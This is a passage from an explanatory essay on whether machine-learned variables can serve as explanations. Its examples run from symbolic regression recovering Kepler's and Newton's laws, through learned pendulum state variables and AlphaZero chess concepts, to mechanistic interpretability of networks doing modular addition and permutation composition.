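because the typical error dropped sharply at this length, from 0.0030 to 0.00014 AU. Someone who knows the equation of an ellipse in terms of angle and distance will recognise Kepler's first law. The number 0.0927 is the eccentricity, which measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. Kepler's own figure was 0.09264.

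Li and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the angle from the date and calculated ω from it. They offered the search program r, r² and r³, along with the same powers of ω, and selected

ω² = 0.000298491/r³

This is r³ω² = c, with a constant within 1% of the modern value for the Sun. The researchers themselves then recognised rω² as an acceleration, a concept that somebody in Kepler's time would have had to invent, and brought in force through F = ma. The data had no column for force, and they think the program might have found the force equation if there had been one. They also warn against reading the result as Kepler's third law, because it comes from one planet at different times and the third law compares several planets. In their view, the machine handles the variables only as symbols, and people have to give them meaning.

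But the equation is only approximately right. Under Kepler's second law, r²ω is constant on a single ellipse, so r³ω² must change with distance. Two pairs of observations from Kepler's table are enough to check this.

| | July–August 1593 | February–March 1585 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance r (AU) | 1.384 | 1.663 |
| ω (degrees per day) | 0.6336 | 0.4377 |
| r²ω | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| r³ω² | 1.06 | 0.88 |

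The longest formula on the program's list is close to the correct relationship. Apart from an erratic cosine term, it is 0.00045/r⁴. Li and colleagues preferred the short formula because it balanced length and accuracy better.

Li and colleagues also got the right force law from the short formula, which they would not have got from the better one. If r⁴ω² is constant, replacing rω² with a makes the acceleration proportional to 1/r³, which is wrong, because rω² equals the acceleration only on a circle. On an ellipse the planet also moves in and out, and its acceleration towards the Sun is rω² minus the rate at which its outward speed changes. Li and colleagues used a formula and a definition that are both exact for circles, and Mars's orbit is nearly circular. So besides knowing that acceleration is the useful factor, someone must know which combination of variables equals it, and when.

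### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits alone. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It learned to predict the next position in an orbit, as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

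Kepler could also predict orbits, so accuracy alone can't establish that the model has learned Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the model generalizes from a small amount of new data. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and tested it on other orbits. If the model relied on these quantities, its predictions would be similar for similar states, but they often differed for nearly identical states and were similar for very different ones.

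They then trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using examples from thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression to search for a formula that reproduced the model's predictions from the true masses, m1 and m2, and the true distance, r. They repeated the search on five random samples.

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1·m2/r² |
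| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Those three can only produce values between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force would be less than twice the weakest. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 AU, and over that range Newton's force between the same two masses changes by a factor of almost 20,000.

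The search could find Newton's law. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned the correct law from the method's predictions for all five samples. When they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search returned m1/e^r. The strange formulas needn't correspond to anything inside the model, because a search for a short formula returns something even when no short formula fits well. The finding that the predictions didn't follow the inverse-square law is better supported.

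Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. The models received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt called each force only an "outcome", so the models may have learned the formula from the many physics texts in their training data but failed to apply it here. A second run with the values labelled as forces would help to settle this.

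### Replies to the transformer result

Two replies from 2026 question what the experiment shows about transformers. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the additional training damaged the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They instead leave the model unchanged and fit a linear readout, which multiplies each of the model's internal values by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On systems unlike those in the training data, they report correlations above 0.90 for quantities read out this way, including the inverse-square force, but only about 0.05 after additional training. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the training made the model discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This is consistent with the three formulas that don't include distance.

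Still, researchers have to train a readout on correct values of the force, so it can only find a factor they already have. Vafa and colleagues add that when several descriptions can be read out of a model, a readout doesn't show which one the model uses. And if the knowledge disappears when the model is trained for a new physics task, it is of little help with that task.

In a second paper, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the training choices that led to the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly. A linear readout of the coordinates from the symbols reached an R² of 0.86, so distances, and therefore forces, were imprecise. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead. At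 first, small errors built up until planets fell into the Sun or flew off, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

The remaining choice was how many past positions the model could see. In Newton's mechanics two are enough when the time step, Δt, is short:

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

A model given only two positions needs the acceleration to make its prediction, while a model given 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to look inside the models for both the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

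| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The labels "Newtonian" for the first model and "Keplerian" for the second are reasonable, though even the lower scores are high. All the simulated planets orbit a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and any model that tracks position will carry some information about force. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can separate mass from acceleration.

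The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike the training data.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) also reports a Keplerian result. The model learned from simulated positions and velocities without physical labels, and the researchers then compared the frequencies in its internal variables with the sizes of the orbits. Frequency was inversely proportional to orbit size raised to the power 1.4991. Kepler's third law gives 1.5, since T² = r³ means 1/T = r^(−3/2). The researchers knew which law to look for, and the result contains no force.

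### A network with force built in

Three years before the transformer experiment, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of NASA data on the orbits of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network's design included force from the start. For each pair of bodies, the network computes an arrow, which it applies to one body and reverses for the other, in line with Newton's third law of motion. It then adds up the arrows on each body and divides the total by a number assigned to that body to get the acceleration. This is F = ma, with the arrows as forces and the number as the mass. The network had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

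Symbolic regression tested over a hundred million equations to describe the part of the network that computes the arrows, and the equation with the best score had the form of Newton's law of gravity. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the equation into the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The concept of mass made it possible to find the formula, which then gave better values for the masses. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

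Lemos and colleagues say this was possible only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Liu and colleagues assumed much less, but they still chose a window of two positions because Newton's equation requires two. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a known concept and discovering a new one. By that distinction, the searches for force inside transformers are verification. Lemos and colleagues discovered a formula from data, but for a factor they had defined beforehand.

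### Whether Kepler's laws explained anything

One could argue that Kepler's laws explained nothing until Newton derived them from more basic principles. Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, they became interpretable only then. The laws gave no reason for the ellipse and couldn't be applied to a falling apple. An astronomer couldn't have learned the mass of Jupiter from distances, angles and periods alone.

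Kepler's laws answered questions that astronomers had. Older models of the planets matched observations for a while and then drifted away from them, and the ellipse removed much of that error. An astronomer who asked why Mars moved around the Sun faster in the summer of 1593 than in early 1585 could learn that it was closer to the Sun, and how much that should change its speed. This may be all the explanation that someone compiling tables of planetary positions needs. The laws seem to have explained the positions of planets but not what makes planets move as they do.

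The formula and the concept can also be discovered in either order. Kepler had his formula decades before anyone had the right concept of force, while Lemos and colleagues needed the concept before their program could find the formula.

Newton had a law for how gravity weakens with distance but no cause for gravity. Li and colleagues note that he described his forces as mathematical rather than physical, which left readers to decide what a force is. Anyone who says Kepler explained nothing because he lacked a cause would have to say the same of Newton.

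## Variables found by machines that had no human name

Lemos and colleagues built a variable for force into their network before it processed any orbits. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, gave theirs only video. The Columbia University team wanted a computer to find a moving object's state variables, the quantities that together describe its condition completely and without overlap. A swinging pendulum has two, the angle of its arm and the angular velocity (how fast the angle changes). A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, has four.

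Each frame of video has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 raw variables. A single frame doesn't show how fast the arms are moving, so the method uses pairs of consecutive frames.

1. A neural network compresses a pair of frames into a much shorter list of numbers (8,192 in one version and 64 in another) and predicts the next pair from the list. These numbers are latent variables, meaning that the network computes them internally and the data don't contain them.
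2. A geometric calculation estimates how many independent variables the list contains. Each pair of frames gives one point in a space of, say, 64 dimensions, but the points may lie on something much thinner, as ink dots lie on a sheet of paper. On a sheet, doubling the radius around a dot quadruples the number of neighbours inside it. If four variables are enough, doubling the radius multiplies the neighbours by 16.
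3. A second network compresses the list to exactly that many numbers and learns to restore the list from them. Chen and colleagues take these few numbers as the state variables.

They also tried giving the first network only as many latent variables as the system needs, but then its predictions broke down.

For the double pendulum, the second step gave an estimate of 4.7 variables, compared with the known 4, according to a statement from Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues round this to 4, the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This rounding rule comes from mechanics, although they describe the method as free of prior knowledge about the physics.

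*Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024) later repeated the estimates and compared them with those of a new method. Lipson also worked on the original study. The first estimates in the table come from Columbia Engineering, including the figure of 2.05 for the single pendulum, which appears in a second article.

| System | Known number | First estimate | Repeat | New method |
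|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | – | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

An elastic double pendulum has six variables, two more than a rigid one, because an arm also stretches. The repeat gave 4.46, which rounds to 4. For the flames, the number fell from 24 to about 10. The method seems to count variables well in simple systems whose answer is already known, but its count for an unfamiliar system may depend heavily on the details of the calculation.

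### Predictions from four unnamed variables

The four variables helped with long-range prediction before anyone knew what they meant. To predict far ahead, a computer has to feed each predicted frame back in as the next input. With 64 or 8,192 latent variables, the predicted double pendulum soon blurred or vanished into the background. With four, the arms stayed recognisable for much longer, although the prediction one step ahead was less accurate. The best compromise was to use the larger set of variables for a few steps and then the four variables for one step, which pulled the prediction back towards a possible state of the pendulum.

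Chen and colleagues also used the variables to detect failed predictions. They trained a network to predict how the four variables change, and measured how far a predicted video departed from this. The gap grew when the arms could no longer be located in the frames, so it could also flag failed predictions of flames or lava lamps, where nobody knows which quantities to check.

The team had less success identifying the variables. Columbia Engineering reports that two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, but nothing matched well.

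Together, the four variables still contain the familiar angles and angular velocities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate these quantities from all four variables, giving it the correct values for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. When they used simpler linear methods to obtain four variables, the angle errors were at least 17 degrees. So the variables can be mapped to human-interpretable factors, at least roughly, but the mapping is itself a neural network that nobody can read, and training it required someone who could already measure the angles.

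In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the work, Kramer points out that the discovered variables have no units and that an expert still has to give them an intuitive meaning. Without units, nobody can apply the check that exposed the mixed variables in the distance formula, which added a velocity to an acceleration.

### How SciNet's variables came to match known ones

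Iten, Metger and colleagues, physicists at ETH Zurich, could identify what their neural network had found (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2018). In one experiment, the network, called SciNet, received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict both directions for up to 50 weeks. Its typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees.

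Mars is hard to predict from Earth because it sometimes appears to move backwards. Seen from the Sun, Earth and Mars always move in one direction. SciNet's data contained only angles measured from Earth, but its two latent variables depended on heliocentric angles, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

The experiment's design made SciNet likely to find the heliocentric angles of Earth and Mars. Iten and colleagues gave it exactly two latent variables and allowed it to update them only by adding a fixed amount every week. They trained it on simulated planets that move in circles at constant speed. On these orbits the heliocentric angles follow the update rule exactly, growing by about 6.9 degrees a week for Earth and 3.7 for Mars. The real Mars doesn't follow this rule, because it moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. One of the two angles was also nearly in the data,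 because the direction of the Sun from Earth is always opposite to the direction of Earth from the Sun.

The researchers recognised the match by plotting each latent variable against the known heliocentric angles. The plots showed that each variable was a linear combination of the two angles, a sum in which each angle has its own weight. The update rule can't separate the angles any further, because their sum and difference also grow by fixed amounts, 10.6 degrees a week for the sum and 3.2 for the difference. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the set-up with another method and also found linear combinations. An astronomer who had never thought of placing the Sun at the centre could not have recognised the match this way, because the plots require the heliocentric angles.

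Iten and colleagues suggest that even without such a hypothesis, people can learn something from the number of latent variables a network needs. They tested this on qubits, the basic units of quantum information. SciNet received the results of some measurements and had to predict others. As they added latent variables, the error dropped until there were two for one qubit and six for a pair, the numbers quantum theory requires. When they withheld certain kinds of measurement, the error stayed high however many latent variables SciNet had. A physicist could conclude from this, without naming any of the variables, that the measurements were incomplete.

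### Why accuracy doesn't determine the variables

Suppose a model calculates its output as y = f(z), where z is its set of latent variables. If r = h(z), where h is any change of variables that can be undone, then y = f(h⁻¹(r)) gives the same output for every input, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer z to r.

The mixed variables in the distance formula made the equation longer, which gave a reason to reject them. Sometimes even this reason is missing. Take a pendulum about 9.8 metres long that swings through small angles. With time in seconds, its angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

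dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ

where d/dt means the rate of change. Now define p = θ − ω and q = θ + ω. They obey

dp/dt = q and dq/dt = −p

These are the same equations with different letters. When θ is 3 degrees and ω is 1 degree per second, p is 2 and q is 4. A search program that has only the numbers can't use accuracy or equation length to choose between the two pairs. A person watching the pendulum has a good reason to prefer θ to p, because a single photograph shows the angle, while p also depends on the speed.

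Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as another possible pair of variables for a pendulum. This example doesn't quite work, because each energy has the same value at a given point whether the arm is swinging up or down. Unlike p and q, the two energies therefore can't determine where the arm will go next.

Each time the Columbia team restarted their program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Columbia Engineering announced the work under a headline about "alternative physics" and concluded that there are other ways to describe the universe. That is true, but it may be less exciting than it sounds, because p and q describe the same pendulum as θ and ω and predict the same swings.

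A theorem extends the point to methods that learn without labels. Researchers call latent variables disentangled if each one follows a separate factor. In pictures of a ball, for example, one latent variable should change with the ball's size and another with its colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that two or more independent factors can be reversibly mixed in infinitely many ways so that every mixed variable depends on every factor, while the mixed variables have the same joint probability distribution as the original factors. Both sets can produce the same pictures with the same frequency, so a method that has only the pictures can't tell which set produced them.

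The simplest case is a dot whose horizontal position, a, and vertical position, b, vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. Moving the dot one unit to the right raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged, but it raises both mixtures by about 0.71. Locatello and colleagues note that the bell curve makes this case intuitive, and that the theorem also covers less convenient distributions, such as a dot that is equally likely to be anywhere in a square.

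The theorem covers any data, but real data may have a structure that a well-designed method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods with six settings each on seven sets of images, and repeated every combination from 50 random starting points. The settings and the starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model may count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

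This calls for some caution about another SciNet result. Iten and colleagues trained it on a pendulum that gradually comes to rest, and gave it three latent variables. One tracked the damping, another tracked the stiffness of the spring, and the third stayed almost constant. To keep the variables independent, SciNet used a version of β-VAE, one of the six methods Locatello and colleagues tested. Iten and colleagues say they didn't leave out any examples on which SciNet failed, but it would still help to know how often the same clean separation appears from different random starting points.

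### What can break the tie

Additional information, such as an intervention that changes one factor and leaves the others alone, can rule out many of the mixtures. A quick tap on the long pendulum changes ω before it changes θ, but it immediately changes both p and q. A few labels can rule out mixtures too. If the measured angle is 3 and the measured angular velocity is 1 when the latent variables are 2 and 4, the latent variables can't be the angle and the angular velocity. Designers can also label all the concepts before training, but then the model's concepts are ones that people already have.

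Time gives weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues assume that the variables people use for physical systems mostly change smoothly, so their method penalises latent variables that jump between frames. The variables from the older Columbia method did jump, and symbolic regression found no good formula for them in terms of angle and angular velocity. The smooth variables were easier to translate. One of the two for the single pendulum was approximately

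z0 = (0.27 − 0.15·sin(θ + 1.48))·sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74·sin(θ) − 0.26

When θ is −0.5, 0 and 0.5 radians, z0 is −0.04, −0.35 and −0.60. Over this range, z0 is therefore a slightly distorted angle that decreases as θ increases, and a physicist can use it with little trouble. But Zhang and colleagues needed the true angle to find the formula that maps between the two, so they have no such formula for the lava lamp or the flames.

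*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also reports that the variables were orderly with smoothness constraints and highly disorganised without them. But smoothness can't separate every mixture, because p and q are just as smooth as θ and ω. Zhang and colleagues accept that their variables may not match the human ones perfectly. When they presented the work at a conference workshop in 2026, their questions for future research still included under what conditions data determine the state variables.

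In their 2025 review, Wetzel and colleagues describe interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into language people understand. For the pendulum, people already had words for what the machine learned. It is harder to see how translation can work when they don't.

### Chess concepts taught through positions

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.

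Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume AlphaZero's network stores a concept as a direction in its activations, which means a list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position expresses the concept. For each concept, they set conditions on the weights and chose the weights that met them with the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept compact. They mainly wanted concepts that lead to a plan over several moves, so they used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network.

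They then kept only the concepts that were both novel and teachable. A concept counted as novel if some component of it appeared in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. To test teachability, they tried to teach the concept to another AI system that didn't have it and checked whether this helped that system with a task.

The filter for novelty can select an idea that people have already considered and rejected, because a direction's absence from human games shows only that people don't play that way. The filter for teachability can also fail, because a concept that is easy for another neural network to learn may still be too hard for a person.

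Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on grandmasters, using puzzles that each consisted of a position and AlphaZero's continuation. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to regroup on the other side. The researchers describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the concept, and tried again. They received no name or formula for the concept. Schut and colleagues write that communicating such knowledge may require a new language, and that they avoided the need for one by relying on the players' ability to generalise from patterns.

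All four players improved at finding the moves that AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. This is good evidence that very strong players can learn something from the examples, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concept behind each set. The sample was very small, and the reported gain compares the players only with their own earlier performance. They may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, for example by looking more often for quiet regrouping moves. A comparison group that studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions would help to separate these explanations. Choosing AlphaZero's moves more often also isn't the same as winning more games, although AlphaZero is strong enough that the two should be connected.

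The four players now have part of what an explanation would need. They can recognise positions where the concept applies and act on it, but they can't calculate how strongly the concept is present in a position and may not be able to tell a student what to look for. The researchers can calculate that strength from their list of weights but wouldn't necessarily find the right move.

### New words for machine concepts

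Kim, one of the researchers behind the chess study, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The three researchers start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose coining new words, both for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. The words should be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

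They tried this on language models with two invented words, one that controls the length of a model's response and one that makes its responses more varied. These examples show that a model can learn a new word for something people want from it. But people already understand length and variety, so the examples don't test whether a person can learn a concept that only the machine had.

A new word also adds little by itself. Suppose the Columbia team had named one of their two unidentified variables "blen". A student would still need to see many videos in which blen is high or low, or a rule for calculating it, before the word meant anything. The four grandmasters had examples but no word, and a word would have made it easier to discuss the idea and write it down, which could help a great deal in spreading it to other people.

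The chess study strongly suggests that an explanation can use factors its audience doesn't already know. Chen and colleagues note that even mass, momentum and acceleration, which are now in school textbooks, took civilisations millennia to formalise. Someone in Kepler's time who accepted only familiar factors would have had to reject Newton's concept of force.

A weaker version of the requirement may still hold, which is that people need some familiar factors to understand new ones. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero's concepts often combine existing chess concepts in ways that go against traditional principles. The grandmasters could therefore build on decades of knowledge about queens, kings and open lines. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players partly because the concepts might lie just beyond what those players could already do alone. A beginner who sees the same positions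 may notice only that the queen moved backwards, so how many familiar factors are needed will depend on the audience.

A new factor also has to be worth the effort of learning it. Acceleration was worth learning because the same quantity applies to planets, apples and braking cars. There is much less reason to learn the double pendulum's two unidentified variables, because running the program again would produce different ones.

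## A small network that adds, explained in two mathematical vocabularies

Researchers have had more success with networks that do arithmetic, where they can check a proposed variable against exact mathematics. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They then worked out its method from its weights, the numbers set during training.

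Mathematicians call clock arithmetic modular addition. On an ordinary clock, eight hours after seven is three, because the count starts again after twelve. In Nanda and colleagues' version, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in its input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right, but it did badly on the pairs it hadn't seen until it had made about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a late jump in accuracy "grokking".

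### Seven plus eight in angles

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is an angle of 30 degrees, written w below. To add a = 7 and b = 8:

1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. Seven o'clock is at 210 degrees, which gives −0.87 and −0.5. Eight o'clock is at 240 degrees, which gives −0.5 and −0.87.
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products. By a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. Similarly, sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb), which is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock.
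3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) and picks the highest.

| Answer c | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 |

The network doesn't need a separate rule for sums above twelve, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same direction.

With 113 hours, one clock hand isn't enough, because the numbers next to the correct answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the answer itself. The network therefore uses five hands, which move 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle per hour. At the correct answer all five cosines are 1, so if they count equally they total 5, compared with −1.97 at the numbers next to it.

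### The evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues found the hands by Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With 113 hours, there are 56 possible frequencies. The first part of the network, which converts symbols into internal values, significantly uses only six, and the later parts use only five. Cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) at these five frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely follow a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

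They also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, an error score that would be about 4.7 if the network gave all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sines and cosines of the five frequencies | 5.27 |

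Without the five frequencies the network does worse than guessing, which is strong evidence that it relies on them. The third row is a little awkward for the explanation, because the simplified network does better than the real one. The five cosines leave out something the network also computes, probably remnants of memorised training pairs. This hardly matters for understanding how the network adds, but anyone who needs its exact scores still has to run it.

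The researchers also used this explanation to look back through the training for signs of the five frequencies. They found that the clock method began to form after about 1,400 passes, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped after about 9,400. But these measurements work only for this task, and Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

### A complete equation that nobody could read

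Two functional explanations of this network were available from the start. The task itself, a + b on a 113-hour clock, is a short description that predicts the trained network's answers. The full set of more than 200,000 weights gives every step exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate explanations that only produce the same outputs as the model from those whose intermediate steps also match. The task description is of the first type. The weights match every step but don't help a reader, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this is usual for neural networks. The variables that matter are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to discover them, as physicists had to discover subatomic particles.

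This counts against the view that an equation in raw variables is always enough, because researchers could interpret the weights only after they thought to describe the numbers as angles. Using angles then made the formula short. Angles are also a factor many people already know, although they may not connect them with addition.

The wrong choice of variables can make an interpretable network hard to understand. Small networks also learn to multiply on a clock, and earlier researchers who looked for waves in them found nearly all frequencies. This suggested that multiplication used a less interpretable method than addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those researchers were looking for the wrong waves, ones suited to addition. The paper uses a version of Fourier analysis made for multiplication and finds only a few frequencies.

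The trick is to replace each number with an exponent. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up the number whose exponent is 5. That number is 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 on this clock. So multiplication is also addition on a clock, once the hours are reordered. This discovery did not change the network's weights.

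Networks can learn to add by methods other than the clock method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, different training settings led to different methods, and that some simpler networks used every available frequency. Nanda and colleagues explained how certain networks add, so researchers still have to check whether each new network adds the same way.

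### Representations and cosets

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as adding hours on a clock. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group, and any two in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Three teams trained small networks to find that single shuffle, and they disagreed about how the networks do it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the clock explanation using group representations. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix, which is a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two input shuffles, then multiplies the result by the matrix for the reverse of each candidate answer. It scores each candidate by the trace of the final matrix,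 the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, and the correct answer gets the highest score. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the earlier score.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) explains the same networks using cosets. A coset here is a set of shuffles that have something in common, such as the 24 that move card 2 to place 4. One neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set by comparing the place where the first shuffle puts card 2 with the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 4. If these are the same place, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays at zero. If they differ, the neuron can become active, and it then favours answers that put card 2 somewhere other than place 4.

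Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrices in the weights, except for a simple representation that only distinguishes odd shuffles from even ones. They also argued that cosets would produce some of the patterns that had seemed to support representations. For example, a candidate answer that puts three of the five cards in the right place shares three of these cosets with the correct answer. In a four-dimensional representation that the networks often learn, this candidate has a trace of 2. The correct answer has all five cosets and a trace of 4. Since the trace is always one less than the number of shared cosets, a correlation with the network's scores can't show whether the network uses representations or cosets.

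Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions are true of individual neurons, but neither fully explains how the neurons work together. The representation account doesn't explain how neurons multiply the matrices. The coset account explains when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not what they add up to for shuffles outside the coset. If they nearly cancelled for many of those shuffles too, the network would make mistakes.

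In Wu and colleagues' account, the network assigns a number to each of the five places a card can occupy between the two shuffles. Each neuron subtracts one place's number from another's and keeps the difference if it is positive. A full circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each pairing of a card with a final place. A single neuron misses the cases where the difference is negative, but Wu and colleagues prove that for certain representations the whole circuit always gives the correct answer the highest score.

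This also explains the earlier observation that networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations far more often than the other. The common one needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues wanted a test of the three accounts that didn't rely on intuition. They argue that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Their program uses each account to build an idealised network, then calculates the correct answer's lead in that network and how much the real network's differences from it could reduce that lead. If the correct answer leads by 10 points and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must get that pair right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test.

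They did this for 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups. For roughly half the networks the guarantee was close to 100%, and for most of the others it was zero. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks that failed departed from their account. In some, the numbers for the five places differed between neurons. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the mean guarantee was 91.7%.

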